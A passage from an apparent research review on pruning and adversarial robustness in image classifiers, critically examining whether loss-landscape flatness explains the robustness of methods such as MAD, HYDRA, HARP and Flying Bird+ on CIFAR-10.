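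Their CIFAR-10 results allow 12 such comparisons. Before fine-tuning, the HARP mask was more robust in all 12, but at a score radius of 0.0075 it was flatter in only six, so choosing the flatter mask would have worked no better than choosing at random.

This failure may be partly because HARP and HYDRA spread their kept weights differently across layers, which changes how many swaps a given score change can cause. The comparison also covers only sharpness over scores. Stutz and colleagues found that flatness of the robust loss over the weights tracks robustness in dense networks. Flatness over the kept weights might rank the pruned networks better than score sharpness does, but the S2AP paper does not report it.

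### Using curvature to select weights

Curvature can also guide pruning without any attempt to flatten the loss. In *Masking Adversarial Damage*, Lee, Kim and Ro (2022) use the second derivatives of the loss on attacked images to decide which weights to remove. Their method, MAD, builds on an older estimate that deleting weight i raises the loss by about ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². The estimate requires a gradient close to zero, but even an adversarially trained network misclassifies too many attacked images for the gradient to be that small.

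MAD therefore first looks for a point where the loss on an attacked image is low. For each image, it learns a soft mask m, with values between 0 and 1, that helps the network classify the attacked version correctly. It then computes

½ [w ⊙ (1 − m)]ᵀ H [w ⊙ (1 − m)]

The full Hessian H is too large to store, so MAD approximates it layer by layer and ignores interactions between output channels. MAD divides the total among the individual weights, averages each weight's share over the images and removes the weights with the lowest averages.

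Lee and colleagues interpret a low value to mean that a weight has little effect on predictions under attack. But a weight also gets a value of zero if its mask entry stays at 1, which could happen because the network depends on that weight in full. The formula cannot distinguish an irrelevant weight from an essential one in this case, so the evidence for MAD has to come from experiments.

In an ablation with a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, removing the lowest-valued weights first, as MAD does, left 45.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 39.7% for random removal and 38.7% for removing the highest-valued weights first. At 99% sparsity, MAD's order was again the best at 35.0%, but removing the highest-valued weights first (30.1%) now beat random removal (28.4%).

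Across three architectures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, MAD's networks were 0.6 to 3.3 points more robust than HYDRA's at 90% sparsity. This lead is uncertain because MAD scored lower in a later benchmark by Piras and colleagues than in its original paper. Even if the lead holds, it does not imply that flatter networks are more robust, because MAD uses curvature to compare weights within one network.

### Sparse training and flatter plots

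In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make a more direct claim about flat landscapes. They keep networks sparse during adversarial training to reduce robust overfitting. Robust Bird takes its mask from the early epochs of ordinary training, then trains the remaining weights adversarially. Flying Bird starts from a random mask and changes it during adversarial training by removing the smallest weights and restoring those with the largest gradients. Flying Bird+ also adjusts the sparsity when it detects overfitting or underfitting.

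The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with sparse networks at 90% sparsity. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, and the gap is the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images.

| Network | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Gap, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense | 51.1% | 43.6% | 38.8 |
| Smaller dense network | 46.8% | 45.5% | 13.9 |
| Random pruning | 47.1% | 45.0% | 15.1 |
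| Robust Bird | 49.1% | 46.6% | 16.6 |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.9% | 49.3% | 15.2 |

Sparsity greatly reduced robust overfitting, but the best sparse checkpoint was no more robust than the best dense one. The result was similar under AutoAttack at 80% sparsity, where Flying Bird+ was 2.5 points ahead of the dense network at the last checkpoint and 0.4 points behind at the best. Early stopping would therefore have made the dense network equally robust, though not smaller.

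Chen and colleagues attribute the narrower gap partly to flatness. In their plots, Flying Bird+ reaches a wider valley in the loss landscape than either the dense network or a randomly pruned one. Chen and colleagues give no sharpness values for these plots, and Stutz and colleagues had found such plots hard to judge.

The numbers also fit poorly with that explanation. Random pruning and Flying Bird+ had almost the same gap, so if Flying Bird+ was flatter, the extra flatness did not narrow the gap further. Flying Bird+ instead beat random pruning on robust accuracy, by 3.8 points at the best checkpoint. The smaller dense network had the narrowest gap and the lowest robust accuracy at that checkpoint, which suggests that much of the narrowing came from having less capacity to fit the attacked training images.

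Plots at 30% sparsity show that Robust Bird starts adversarial training with a flatter loss landscape than a dense or randomly pruned network. At 80% sparsity, its best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.9%, below the dense network's 47.4%, but it beat random pruning under PGD, 50.2% to 49.3%. The flatter start and a better choice of connections may each have contributed to that gain over random pruning, but the experiment changed both together, so it can't separate their effects.
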